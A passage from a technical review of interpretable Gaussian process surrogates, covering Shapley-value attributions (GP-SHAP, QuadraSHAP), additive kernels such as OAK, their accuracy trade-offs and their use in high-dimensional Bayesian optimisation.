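$$g_1(x_1) = x_1\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

and the curve for $x_2$ is flat for the same reason, although the two inputs determine the output completely. OAK's main effects would be flat too, but OAK would also return the interaction as a component. With partial dependence, the user has to look for it. One way is to plot the individual curves behind the average, which here are straight lines with slopes equal to $x_2$, some rising and some falling. Another is to average over all inputs except two and plot a surface. Surfaces have the same weakness one order higher, since $x_1x_2x_3$ gives flat curves and flat surfaces.

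The choice of settings to average over matters as well. Moosbauer and colleagues studied Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses a surrogate to choose the next resource-intensive trial. The search leaves parts of the input space almost unexplored, but an average over the whole space gives these parts the same weight as the rest. On a standard two-input test function, the GP's individual curves were less accurate and more uncertain in the underexplored parts. Moosbauer and colleagues therefore split the space into regions within which uncertainty is similar and draw a separate curve for each, so that the user can see which curves to trust.

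### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Someone who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction usually turns to Shapley values. The calculation starts from a value function $v(S)$, which gives the prediction one would make knowing only the inputs in the set $S$. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. The Shapley value of input $i$ is its average change over all possible orders:

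$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The values add up to the difference between the prediction with all inputs known and the prediction with none. An input that never changes $v$ gets zero, and two inputs with interchangeable effects get equal values. When two models are added together, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two models. No other formula has all of these properties.

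In the earlier example $f = x_1x_2$, at the point $(2,3)$, the expected output is 0 if we know neither input or only one, and 6 if we know both. Whichever input comes last adds 6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 3. These values show at least the size of the interaction that the average curves missed. For a first-order model with centred curves and independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is the height of its curve.

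The axioms don't determine how to define $v$. A common choice keeps the inputs in $S$ at their actual values and averages the prediction over the others. This average can use either the overall distribution of the other inputs or their distribution given those in $S$. The two averages are equal when the inputs are independent.

### GP-SHAP

Ordinary Shapley software treats the model as a fixed function, so its attributions don't reflect a GP's uncertainty. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, treat each attribution as a random variable. Their method, GP-SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the expected value of $f$ given the inputs in $S$. Because $f$ is random under the posterior, so is $v(S)$. Taking an expectation over the inputs and computing Shapley values are both linear operations, so the attributions are jointly normal. GP-SHAP therefore gives a mean and variance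 for each attribution and the covariances between them.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the conditional distribution of the missing inputs. GP-SHAP estimates the expectation directly as a weighted sum of the model's predictions at the training points:

$$\hat v(S) = \mathbf{b}_S^\top\,\bar{\mathbf f}, \qquad \mathbf{b}_S = (K_S+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_S.$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf f}$ holds the predictions, $K_S$ and $\mathbf{k}_S$ hold kernel values computed from only the inputs in $S$, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that stabilises the inversion. Training points that resemble the new point in the known inputs tend to get more weight. The covariance between $\hat v(S)$ and $\hat v(S')$ is $\mathbf{b}_S^\top C\,\mathbf{b}_{S'}$, where $C$ is the posterior covariance matrix at the training points.

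The user has to choose $\lambda$, and a large value pulls all the estimates towards zero. The formula smooths the predictions even when $S$ contains every input, so the attributions may not add up exactly to the GP's own prediction. The error bars include uncertainty about $f$ but not errors in the weights $\mathbf{b}_S$, which could be large with few data or many known inputs.

With $D$ inputs there are $2^D$ sets of inputs, so for larger problems GP-SHAP uses a random sample of them. A variant called BayesGP-SHAP adds the resulting sampling error to the error bars. Chau and colleagues compared the sampling error with the uncertainty from the GP on California house prices, using eight inputs. The sampling error was about the same for every input, while the GP uncertainty varied between inputs. Both generally fell with more data and more sampled sets.

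Differences in uncertainty between inputs can matter to a user. In a model of 569 breast tumours with 30 inputs, two measurements contributed about equally to the prediction for one patient, but one contribution was much more uncertain. To summarise over all patients, Chau and colleagues rank inputs by the average absolute attribution, including its uncertainty, and this moved the uncertain measurement above another that otherwise ranked higher. But an attribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average absolute value of 0.8, so an input can rank highly just because its attribution is uncertain.

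### Exact values for product kernels

Sampling becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet measured the relative error of sampled attributions, summed over all inputs, for models with a squared-exponential kernel. With ten inputs, 200 sampled sets gave an error of about 0.005. With 50 inputs, 200 sets gave an error above 9, or about 18% per input, and reducing the total to about 0.05 took 100,000 sets.

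*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact calculation is generally feasible only for models with a structure that an algorithm can exploit. Product kernels have one. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of products, so Mohammadi and colleagues remove an input by replacing its factor with 1:

$$v(S) = \sum_{r=1}^n \alpha_r\prod_{j\in S}k_j(x_j,x_{rj}).$$

PKeX-Shapley needs no background data or estimated distribution. It computes all $D$ attributions in about $nD^2$ operations, using the same kind of recursion that sums the terms of the all-orders kernel.

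The definition is convenient but odd, because a factor of 1 for every training point would require the new point to match all of them at once. Suppose a GP with one input and a lengthscale of 1 has noise-free outputs of 1 at both $x=0$ and $x=3$. Each weight $\alpha_r$ is 0.99, so removing the input gives a baseline prediction of 1.98. Few users would expect this baseline, which gives the input an attribution of $1-1.98=-0.98$ at $x=0$ even though the prediction there equals the average over the data.

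Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, removed the need for it. Their method can replace missing inputs with values from real background points and still get exact results. For one training point and one background point, let $u_j$ be the kernel factor for the new point's value of input $j$, and $\tilde u_j$ the factor for the background point's value. The contribution to the Shapley value of input $i$, before multiplying by $\alpha_r$, is

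$$(u_i-\tilde u_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\big[(1-t)\,\tilde u_j+t\,u_j\big]\,dt.$$

The product is the average over random sets that include each of the other inputs with probability $t$, and integrating over $t$ gives sets of each size their correct Shapley weight. The integrand is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $D-1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the integral exactly with $\lceil D/2 \rceil$ points. For eight inputs, this means using four points instead of 256 sets. The user then sums the results over the training points and averages them over the background points.

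Fewer points are enough if the user accepts a tiny error. For squared-exponential models with up to 1,000 inputs, four or five typically guaranteed an error below one millionth. With the factor-of-1 rule, QuadraSHAP explained a prediction with 5,000 inputs in 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, while PKeX-Shapley took 79 seconds with 1,000. An additive kernel is therefore no longer necessary for exact Shapley values. But both methods explain only the posterior mean, so unlike GP-SHAP they give no error bars.

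### What a short explanation leaves out

Some post-hoc explanations are exact, despite the common objection that they only approximate the model. Sampled attributions and estimated conditional expectations are approximations, but QuadraSHAP is exact when it uses enough quadrature points, and a partial dependence curve is an exact average of the fitted model over the chosen settings. The more serious problem is that a short explanation discards information even when it is exact.

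With independent inputs of mean zero, again, the functions $x_1x_2$ and $1.5x_1+x_2$ both equal 6 at $(2,3)$, and in both cases each input has a Shapley value of 3. If $x_2$ changes to $-3$, the first function falls to $-6$ and the second to 0. An engineer who has only the attributions cannot tell which will happen. The components of an additive model would show the difference.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that the engineer still has the full model and can compute its prediction at $(2,-3)$. A slightly incomplete account of an accurate model may also be more useful than a complete account of an inaccurate one. This argument is convincing when the additive kernel predicts worse. When the two kernels predict equally well, the additive model has the advantage, because a user can compute the same summaries from it and also inspect the components that produce them.

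Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) stress that surrogates with identical accuracy can rely on very different relationships between inputs and output. An engineer could then base a design on a quirk of the surrogate. The paper recommends comparing explanations across several surrogates and, where possible, with the simulator itself. This check applies to additive GPs too.

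### Summarising an additive model

Additive models can also need a summary. With 20 inputs and interactions up to order five, OAK has 21,699 components. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can work out an input's overall contribution by reading so many functions. They add that even a GAM may be opaque to a doctor or other user without statistical training. They therefore fit an OAK-style model and compute Shapley values from its components.

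The value of a set of inputs is the sum of all components that depend only on inputs in that set:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} f_T(\mathbf{x}_T).$$

Suppose that at some point a two-input model has $f_1=2$, $f_2=-1$ and $f_{12}=3$. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 2, and $x_2$ then adds $-1+3=2$. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds $-1$, and $x_1$ then adds $2+3=5$. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives $\phi_1=3.5$ and $\phi_2=0.5$, which sum to 4, the difference between the model's output and its constant term.

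There is a shortcut, because the Shapley value always splits a component equally among its inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{f_T(\mathbf{x}_T)}{|T|}.$$

Each input keeps its main effect and gets half of the interaction, so $\phi_1=2+1.5$ and $\phi_2=-1+1.5$. The attribution for $x_2$ is positive, which hides that its main effect lowers the prediction. With only two inputs, a user would do better to look at the three components.

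In *Explainable Attribution using Additive Gaussian Processes*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2024) obtain the same value function by averaging the prediction over the missing inputs. When the inputs are independent, every OAK component that involves a missing input averages to zero, so OAK, unlike GP-SHAP, does not require estimating conditional expectations.

They propose OAK for three tasks in industrial systems and illustrate each with a small simulated example. To attribute output variance to the inputs, they divide each component's variance equally among the inputs involved. For the earlier function $x_1+x_2^2+x_1x_2$, whose Sobol indices were 25%, 50% and 25%, this rule gives 37.5% to $x_1$ and 62.5% to $x_2$. To study a system update, they add a yes-or-no input that marks whether each observation came from the old or the new system. Its main effect is the average shift, which the fitted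 model correctly estimated as 4, and its interactions with the other inputs show which of their effects changed.

Lu and colleagues explain a change in the output by giving each input the change in its main effect plus half the change in the interaction. Suppose that only $x_2$ changes, and that $f_1$ stays at 2 while $f_2$ rises from $-1$ to 1 and $f_{12}$ falls from 3 to 1. The prediction stays the same, but $x_1$ gets $-1$ and $x_2$ gets $+1$, so $x_1$ seems to have lowered the output even though it didn't change. Using the old inputs as the background point in an ordinary Shapley calculation avoids this, because an unchanged input then always gets zero.

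### Computing the attributions without listing the components

Adding up millions of components would be slow, so Mohammadi and colleagues rearrange the sum. Every component that involves $x_1$ contains the factor $\tilde k_1$, the constrained kernel for that input, which they take outside the sum. With three inputs, the result for each training point is

$$\ell_1 = \tilde k_1\Big[\sigma_1^2+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{2}\big(\tilde k_2+\tilde k_3\big)+\frac{\sigma_3^2}{3}\,\tilde k_2\tilde k_3\Big].$$

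The divisors 2 and 3 split the interactions equally among their features. The brackets contain the same sums of products as the all-orders kernel, so the Newton–Girard recursion computes them without listing every term. Multiplying the vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_1$ by the GP's weights gives the mean attribution $\boldsymbol{\ell}_1^\top\boldsymbol{\alpha}$. A similar recursion gives the variance, including the covariances between components.

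Mohammadi and colleagues state that computation time grows with the square of the number of inputs, $D$. This holds for a single attribution, but their algorithm as written repeats the recursion for every input, so computing all $D$ attributions takes time proportional to $D^3$. PKeX-Shapley shares partial results between inputs, and the same technique would reduce the total time for the means to $D^2$.

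The method is fast either way. The table shows the average time to explain one prediction in their tests. The naive method added up the contributions of all subsets and computed only the means.

| Inputs | Recursive method | Naive enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 s | 1.35 s |
| 22 | 0.62 s | over 2,600 s |
| 25 | not stated | unfinished after 5 hours |
| 100 | a few seconds | not feasible |

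The comparison somewhat overstates the recursion's speed advantage. According to the appendix, the models in the synthetic and real experiments had no interactions above order five. With 22 inputs, such a model has 35,442 components, compared with 4.2 million subsets of the inputs. Listing the components and dividing each by its order would be much faster than the naive method.

The error bars let a user assess how likely one input is to matter more than another. For one building in an energy-use data set, two inputs had similar average attributions, but one attribution was far more uncertain. Drawing 1,000 samples from the joint distribution of the attributions gives the probability that each input has the larger effect. Other researchers have used GP attributions to explain an optimiser's suggestions to its users.

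### Do the tests support the claims?

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the attributions on simulated data with 20 independent inputs, of which two to four affected the output. They explained 500 predictions for each data set and checked how highly each method ranked the inputs that mattered. The exact method identified these inputs more reliably than its competitors did. The competitors included LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, and several versions of SHAP that used 1,024 samples.

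This test measures local explanations against a global standard. One of the simulated outputs contains the term $-0.5x_2^2$, where $x_2$ is standard normal. At $x_2=1$ the term equals its average, so the correct attribution there is zero, but the test penalises a method for ranking $x_2$ low. Another test, on real data, removed the top-ranked inputs and measured how much the prediction changed. To remove an input, Mohammadi and colleagues dropped every component containing it, which is also how their value function treats a missing input. The test therefore favours their method over those that define a missing input differently.

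They also used the variance-based attributions to select inputs. For each of nine real data sets, they kept the top 20% of inputs and trained a random forest on them. On a sonar data set, the forest reached 95% accuracy, compared with 76% when they ranked inputs by the Sobol indices of the main effects alone. This supports counting interactions when ranking inputs. A ranking from an ensemble of decision trees did almost as well as theirs, matching it on six data sets and doing worse on three.

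Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from these experiments that "interpretability does not come at the cost of predictive performance" when a model has the right structure, but their appendix doesn't support this. Its accuracy figures are for the random forests and show only how useful the selected inputs were. None of the experiments compares the additive GP's predictions with those of a GP with an unrestricted kernel. Testing the claim would require fitting GPs with both kernels to the same data and comparing their errors on new points.

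## What additivity costs in accuracy and in search

Duvenaud and colleagues fitted additive and unrestricted GPs to the same data in 2011, and Lu and colleagues did so with OAK in 2022. In both studies the additive model was more accurate on some data sets and much less accurate on others. A model without interactions keeps a fixed error from the interactions it leaves out, however many observations it gets, but it can learn the rest of the function from far fewer observations than an unrestricted model needs.

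### The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose that the inputs are independent and that $g$ is any sum of a constant and one-input curves. In terms of the functional ANOVA components of $f$, the difference between $f$ and $g$ is

$$f - g = \Big[f_0 + \sum_i f_i - g\Big] + \sum_{|u|\ge 2} f_u.$$

The bracket contains only a constant and one-input curves. Each interaction $f_u$ averages to zero over each of its inputs, so its product with the bracket averages to zero, as does its product with any other interaction. The mean squared error is then

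$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_0+\sum_i f_i-g\big)^2\Big] + \sum_{|u|\ge 2}\mathbb{V}[f_u].$$

A model can bring the first term to zero by learning the main effects. The second term does not contain $g$, so the best additive approximation leaves exactly the variance of the omitted interactions unexplained. If the model also includes all pairwise interactions, the same argument holds, with the last sum starting at three-way interactions.

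For the earlier function $x_1+x_2^2+x_1x_2$, a first-order model can account for at most 75% of the variance. For the Friedman function, a first-order model misses 7.5% of the variance, which corresponds to a root mean squared error of 1.34. In Gramacy's example, an ordinary GP with separate lengthscales reached an error of 0.65 after 200 noisy observations, which is lower than a first-order GP could reach with any number of observations.

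### How much faster an additive model learns

Charles Stone's results from the 1980s show how much faster estimation error can fall when the function is additive. Let $s$ measure smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With $n$ observations, the mean squared error of the best possible estimator falls as $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$ for a general function of $D$ inputs, but as $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ for a sum of one-input curves, however many inputs there are.

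With $s=2$, $D=8$ and $n=1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the two rates give 0.1 for an estimator that allows every interaction and 0.004 for an additive one. The first estimator would need about 16 million observations to reach 0.004. The table extends the comparison for a function with variance 1. Its last column shows how much variance the omitted interactions can have before the unrestricted model becomes more accurate.

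| Observations | Any function of eight inputs | Sum of eight curves | Break-even interaction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.0006 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |

The additive model is more accurate than the unrestricted model when data are scarce or interactions are weak, and less accurate when data are plentiful or interactions are strong. If there is any interaction, the unrestricted model must eventually become more accurate as data are added, because its error keeps falling while the additive model's error levels off.

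These numbers show the direction of the trade-off but are a poor guide to the break-even point in practice. For the Friedman data, with seven inputs and 200 observations, the same rates put break-even at 13% of the variance. The interaction accounts for only 7.5%, so the additive model should have been more accurate. But the ordinary GP's squared error was just 1.8% of the variance, well below the additive model's floor of 7.5%. The Friedman function is much smoother than $s=2$ assumes, and extra inputs increase the error less when the function is smooth. With $s=10$, the rate for eight inputs and 1,000 observations gives 0.007 instead of 0.1. Two of the seven inputs also had no effect, and the GP could learn to ignore them.

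For models between the two extremes, the rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+R)}$, where $R$ is the number of inputs in the largest interaction. With $s=2$ and 1,000 observations, a model with all pairs has a rate of 0.01, much closer to the first-order model's 0.004 than to the unrestricted model's 0.1. By this reckoning, a user who suspects interactions loses little accuracy by adding every pair, and can still plot the result.

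### First-order, ordinary and all-orders GPs on the same data

Duvenaud and colleagues compared a GP using their all-orders kernel with a first-order GP, an ordinary GP with a squared-exponential kernel and separate lengthscales, and two other methods. They averaged the results over ten random train-test splits and started the optimiser from several random points for every GP. The table gives the mean squared errors on the regression data.

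| Data set | Linear regression | First-order GP | Ordinary GP | All-orders GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.404 | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.089 |
| Pumadyn | 0.641 | 0.598 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
| Servo | 0.523 | 0.281 | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| Housing | 0.289 | 0.161 | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| Bach | 1.031 | 1.259 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Leaving out interactions raised the error considerably on four of the five data sets. The first-order GP had nearly twice the ordinary GP's error for the robot arm in pumadyn, more than twice for servo, and 28 times for the set labelled "bach", where it did worse than even a linear regression. On the fifth, concrete, the first-order GP was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and the all-orders kernel cut the error by about 40% compared with either. The concrete data contain both strong main effects and real interactions, and only the all-orders kernel can weight the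 two separately.

A model with a small squared error can still have poor error bars. On the concrete dataset, the first-order GP predicted slightly better than the ordinary GP but gave the test outputs a lower probability density. The average negative log likelihood (lower is better) was 0.467 for the first-order GP, 0.398 for the ordinary GP and 0.114 for the GP with the all-orders kernel. Overconfidence like that in the four-corner example could explain the first-order GP's worse score, but the published averages are not enough to establish the cause.

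Classification gave a different picture. The first-order GP made fewer errors than the ordinary GP on four of six data sets.

| Data set | Logistic regression | First-order GP | Ordinary GP | All-orders GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 16.1% | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.5% |
| Pima | 24.4% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| Liver | 45.1% | 29.8% | 31.2% | 30.1% |
| Sonar | 26.8% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Breast | 7.6% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
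| Ionosphere | 16.8% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% |

This is roughly what the learning rates predict. All six data sets are small, with 208 to 768 cases, and a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a measurement. Logistic regression did best on the heart data, so 297 patients may have been too few to support even flexible curves.

On the pima and liver data sets, the all-orders kernel relied almost entirely on interactions, yet a model without interactions made slightly fewer errors on each. A doctor could have had eight readable curves for pima without losing accuracy. These results support Lu and colleagues' suspicion that the learned orders exaggerated the complexity of the data.

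The all-orders kernel was the safest choice overall, since it was never significantly worse than any other method in Duvenaud and colleagues' paired tests. Bach's selective search, which uses preset weights, fell between the first-order and all-orders GPs on all five regression sets. Learning the weights seems to have mattered as much as allowing the interactions.

### OAK against standard machine-learning models

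OAK's constraint on its components could in principle reduce accuracy. When Lu and colleagues repeated most of these experiments with five-fold cross-validation, they found no significant differences between OAK, the unconstrained all-orders kernel and an ordinary GP. They then ran OAK on 24 further regression and 29 classification data sets, with ten random splits each.

| Average over data sets | OAK | Sparse ordinary GP | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
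|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: root mean squared error | 0.475 | 0.478 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| Regression: log likelihood | −0.229 | −0.295 | −0.652 | −0.891 |
| Classification: accuracy | 87.2% | 85.9% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| Classification: log likelihood | −0.267 | −0.291 | −0.283 | −0.306 |

Gradient boosting, which sums many small decision trees, is a standard strong method for tabular data. OAK had lower error than gradient boosting on 12 of the 24 regression datasets and higher error on the other 12, although on one of the first 12 its error was lower by just 0.001. Compared with the ordinary sparse GP, OAK had lower error on 14 datasets, higher error on nine, and the same error on one.

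The comparison favours OAK because the gradient boosting, neural network and other scikit-learn models ran at the library's default settings, and tuning usually improves such models. The regression log likelihoods also favour GPs, because a standard boosted model or neural network predicts a single number, without error bars that widen where data are sparse. A fair summary is that OAK performed on par with untuned standard models.

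The averages hide very large differences. The table shows root mean squared errors for six of the regression datasets. A model that always predicted the average target value would have an error of about 1.

| Data set | Observations | Inputs | OAK | Linear regression | Sparse ordinary GP | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bike | 17,379 | 17 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
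| pendulum | 630 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| kin40k | 40,000 | 8 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| airfoil | 1,503 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| pol | 15,000 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| protein | 45,730 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

In the last three rows, OAK did worse than linear regression, which has no interactions either, so missing interactions can't explain the gap. A linear function is a sum of one-input curves, which OAK's first-order components can reproduce closely. Something must therefore have gone wrong in the fitting, such as a poor optimum or too coarse a sparse approximation. The airfoil results support this, because OAK's error there varied greatly between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.17. When an additive GP gives a poor result, it is worth comparing it first with a straight-line fit. If the GP does worse,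 adding interactions is unlikely to help.

On kin40k, OAK beat the sparse ordinary GP because the sparse approximation held the ordinary GP back, so the result does not show that high-order interactions are useless there. A support vector machine, whose default kernel in scikit-learn is a squared exponential in all the inputs, had an error of only 0.21, which shows that an unrestricted kernel suits these data very well. More generally, Lu and colleagues fitted OAK exactly on small regression sets but used a stochastic approximation for the ordinary GP, so the differences between the OAK and ordinary GP columns do not measure the effect of the kernel alone.

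On the two larger applications, they reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| SUSY (particle collisions) | AUC | Churn (bank customers) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.867 | OAK | 0.856 |
| OAK | 0.865 | TabTransformer | 0.856 |
| Neural network with dropout | 0.856 | XGBoost | 0.853 |
| Sparse ordinary GP | 0.852 | Neural network | 0.846 |
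| Boosted decision trees | 0.850 | TabNet | 0.785 |

OAK beat the unrestricted GP by 0.013 on the five million collision events, although the learning rates would favour the unrestricted GP with that much data. This is probably because no one can fit a GP of this size exactly, and OAK needs fewer inducing variables. This gives additivity an advantage on large data sets that the classical theory does not account for. On the churn data, the gaps between the top three models are smaller than the standard deviations across splits, so their order means little.

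Most of the figures for competing models in this table come from papers published in 2020. Tabular modelling has advanced since then, notably with prior-data fitted networks, which are trained on many synthetic data sets before being applied to the user's data. The 2022 results show that OAK was competitive with the models of its time, but not how much accuracy a user would give up today by choosing it over the best tabular model.

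### Why additive surrogates looked attractive for search

In Bayesian optimisation, accuracy matters only as far as it helps the search find good settings. An additive surrogate can be wrong about an interaction and still lead the search to a good setting. In the four-corner example, it predicted 17 for a corner whose true value was 22, but 17 was still the highest prediction, so a search for the maximum would have evaluated that corner and found the true value.

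The search fails when the interaction reverses the direction of an effect. Suppose the output is 10 at the starting point, and falls to 7 if only the first input changes and to 6 if only the second does. A first-order GP then predicts $7+6-10=3$ for changing both, and without noise its standard deviation there is zero. The model therefore gives no reason to try that point, even if its true output is 20. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (Binois and Wycoff, 2022) identifies zero variance at untried points as a drawback of additive kernels for exploration.

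Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015) make the theoretical case for accepting that risk in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*. They assume that the inputs divide into $M$ separate groups of at most $d$ inputs each, and that the function is a sum with one component per group. They measure a search by its regret, the gap between the best possible output and each trial's output, summed over all trials.

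A general result by Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues ties regret to the maximum information gain $\gamma_T$, the most that $T$ noisy trials could reveal about the function under the prior. If $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, a few trials are enough to learn most of what there is to know. For a squared-exponential kernel on all $D$ inputs, the bound on $\gamma_T$ contains $(\log T)^{D+1}$. For the additive kernel, Kandasamy and colleagues prove a bound proportional to

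$$D\,d^d\,(\log T)^{d+1}.$$

With an additive kernel, the bound grows exponentially only with the group size, and the number of inputs is just a multiplier. With 1,000 trials, $\log T$ is about 6.9. Ignoring constants, eight one-input components give $8\times6.9^2\approx380$, while a single eight-input component gives $6.9^9$, or about 36 million. The second figure is so far above the number of trials that the bound is uninformative.

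Their second argument concerns computation. At each step, the search has to find the point that maximises an acquisition function, a score that rewards a high predicted output and high uncertainty. With ten inputs and ten values per input, a grid contains ten billion points. The algorithm Add-GP-UCB avoids this by giving each group its own score:

$$\tilde\varphi(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\mu^{(j)}(\mathbf{x}^{(j)}) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma^{(j)}(\mathbf{x}^{(j)})\Big].$$

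Here $\mu^{(j)}$ and $\sigma^{(j)}$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of component $j$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain points. Each bracket depends on only one group of inputs, so the algorithm can maximise the brackets separately. Five groups of two inputs each need only 500 grid points.

However, the score adds up the components' standard deviations, which ignores the negative covariances between them. In the four-corner example, each component has a standard deviation of 6.3 at both of its values. The sum is 12.6 at every corner, including the three whose outputs are already known, so it does not direct the search toward the fourth.

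The regret bound for Add-GP-UCB is also less certain than the bound on information gain. Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause pointed out an error in one equation of the regret proof, and the error is acknowledged in a note in the paper. The regret bound depends on that equation, unlike the argument that additive functions are easier to learn.

### What the first experiments showed

Kandasamy and colleagues tested the method on synthetic functions with 10 to 120 inputs, comparing additive models with various group sizes to an ordinary GP. Almost all the additive models did better than the ordinary GP, even when their groups did not match the true ones. The model given the true grouping did best when the true groups were small, but when they contained 11 or more inputs, additive models with smaller, wrong groups did better. A simple model that misdescribes the function can guide the search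 better than a correct one that is too complex to fit with few trials.

They also ran two realistic tests. The first searched for the best-fitting parameters of a cosmological model of galaxy data, with nine real inputs and 11 irrelevant ones they had added. The second tuned the 22 thresholds of a well-known face-detection program on 1,000 images. Every additive version beat the ordinary GP on the galaxy data. On face detection, all of them did except the version with a separate curve for each threshold, and the search also found better thresholds than the program's own.

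The best group sizes were five inputs for the galaxy data and six for face detection, and the paper recommends trying sizes between 3 and 12. Components of that size are no easier to plot than an ordinary GP. In these experiments, additivity helped the search but did not make the surrogate readable, and the fully readable version performed worst.

To keep decisions fast, the experiments also limited how many points each method could check when maximising its acquisition function. This limit affects the ordinary GP, which must search over all inputs at once, far more than the additive models, which search over small groups. Some of the additive models' advantage may therefore come from an easier search rather than better predictions.

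### The difficulty of finding the right groups

A user rarely knows which inputs belong together, and the number of possible groupings is enormous. With $M$ groups of $d$ inputs each, there are

$$\frac{D!}{(d!)^M\,M!}$$

of them. Dividing 20 inputs into four groups of five can be done in about 489 million ways. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore tried a small random sample of groupings, in proportion to the number of inputs, and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood. They repeated this every 25 trials.

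Binois and Wycoff review several more careful methods. One explores groupings with a Markov chain that moves between similar groupings and tends to stay where the marginal likelihood is high. Another learns a graph of which inputs interact, which allows groups to overlap. Others draw groupings at random instead of trying to learn the true one. According to the survey, learning the structure is difficult because data are scarcest at the start of a search, when the structure would be most useful, and because every trial spent learning it leaves one fewer for exploiting it.

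Searching for an optimum also conflicts with learning which inputs to group together. Detecting an interaction requires trials that change two inputs separately and together, including combinations that look unpromising, and an optimiser avoids those combinations. A grouping learned during a search may therefore be good enough to guide the next trial but still be a poor account of which inputs interact. Even random groupings can help a search, although their components have no meaning for an engineer.

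### Ordinary GPs with longer lengthscales

*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) argues that ordinary GPs had trouble guiding searches over many inputs because of the usual assumptions about lengthscales. For almost a decade, researchers had commonly assumed that a GP needed some restriction, such as additivity, to guide such a search.

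Points in a high-dimensional space are far apart. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random points is $D/6$. With six inputs and a lengthscale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of $e^{-2}\approx0.14$, so an observation at one helps predict the value at the other. With 24 inputs and the same lengthscale, the correlation is $e^{-8}\approx0.0003$. Hvarfner and colleagues show that under this second prior even 5,000 observations are practically independent of one another. Each trial then improves predictions almost nowhere beyond its immediate neighbourhood, and the search stays close to the best point found so far.

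They fix this by letting the typical lengthscale grow with $\sqrt D$. With 24 inputs it doubles to 1, and the correlation returns to 0.14. They do this through the prior on the lengthscales, so the data can still shorten the lengthscale of an important input. The kernel is still a product over all inputs and allows every interaction, but it assumes that the function changes slowly along most inputs.

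Hvarfner and colleagues tested the rescaled GP on five problems with 124 to 6,392 inputs, including car design and the control of a simulated walking robot. It came first by a wide margin on two and was among the top two on the others. RD-UCB, an additive method with random groupings, did not win on any of the five. The researchers still expect specialised methods to do better when those methods' assumptions are true. They conclude that users should assume additivity only "when prior knowledge supports" it, and not because high dimensions seem to require it.

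This removes the main practical reason for choosing an additive surrogate when the only goal is a good optimum, but it does not give the user an explanation. One of the five problems had 388 inputs, and earlier work had found three of them to be particularly active. The rescaled GP searched well but did not consistently give those three shorter lengthscales than the rest, so an engineer would have found a good setting without learning much about which inputs had produced it.

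### Later replies and interpretable surrogates

Longer lengthscales favor smoother functions, and *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes this preference to its extreme by using nearly linear functions. It proposes a modified linear kernel and presents it as competitive once the search corrects for some problems with the geometry. A linear function is the simplest additive model, with one slope per input. If something close to it can guide a search over hundreds of inputs, interactions may matter less for finding good settings than for predicting their outputs. However, the modification changes how the inputs enter the kernel, so the fitted model may not have one readable slope per input.

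*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large comparison. It tests six leading methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, using 20 random starts for each and up to 1,000 trials per run. It treats the rescaled GP as the state of the art and finds no compelling evidence that more complex surrogates, such as Bayesian neural networks, improve on it. None of the six methods learns an additive grouping, so the benchmark does not show how well a modern additive surrogate such as OAK would perform.

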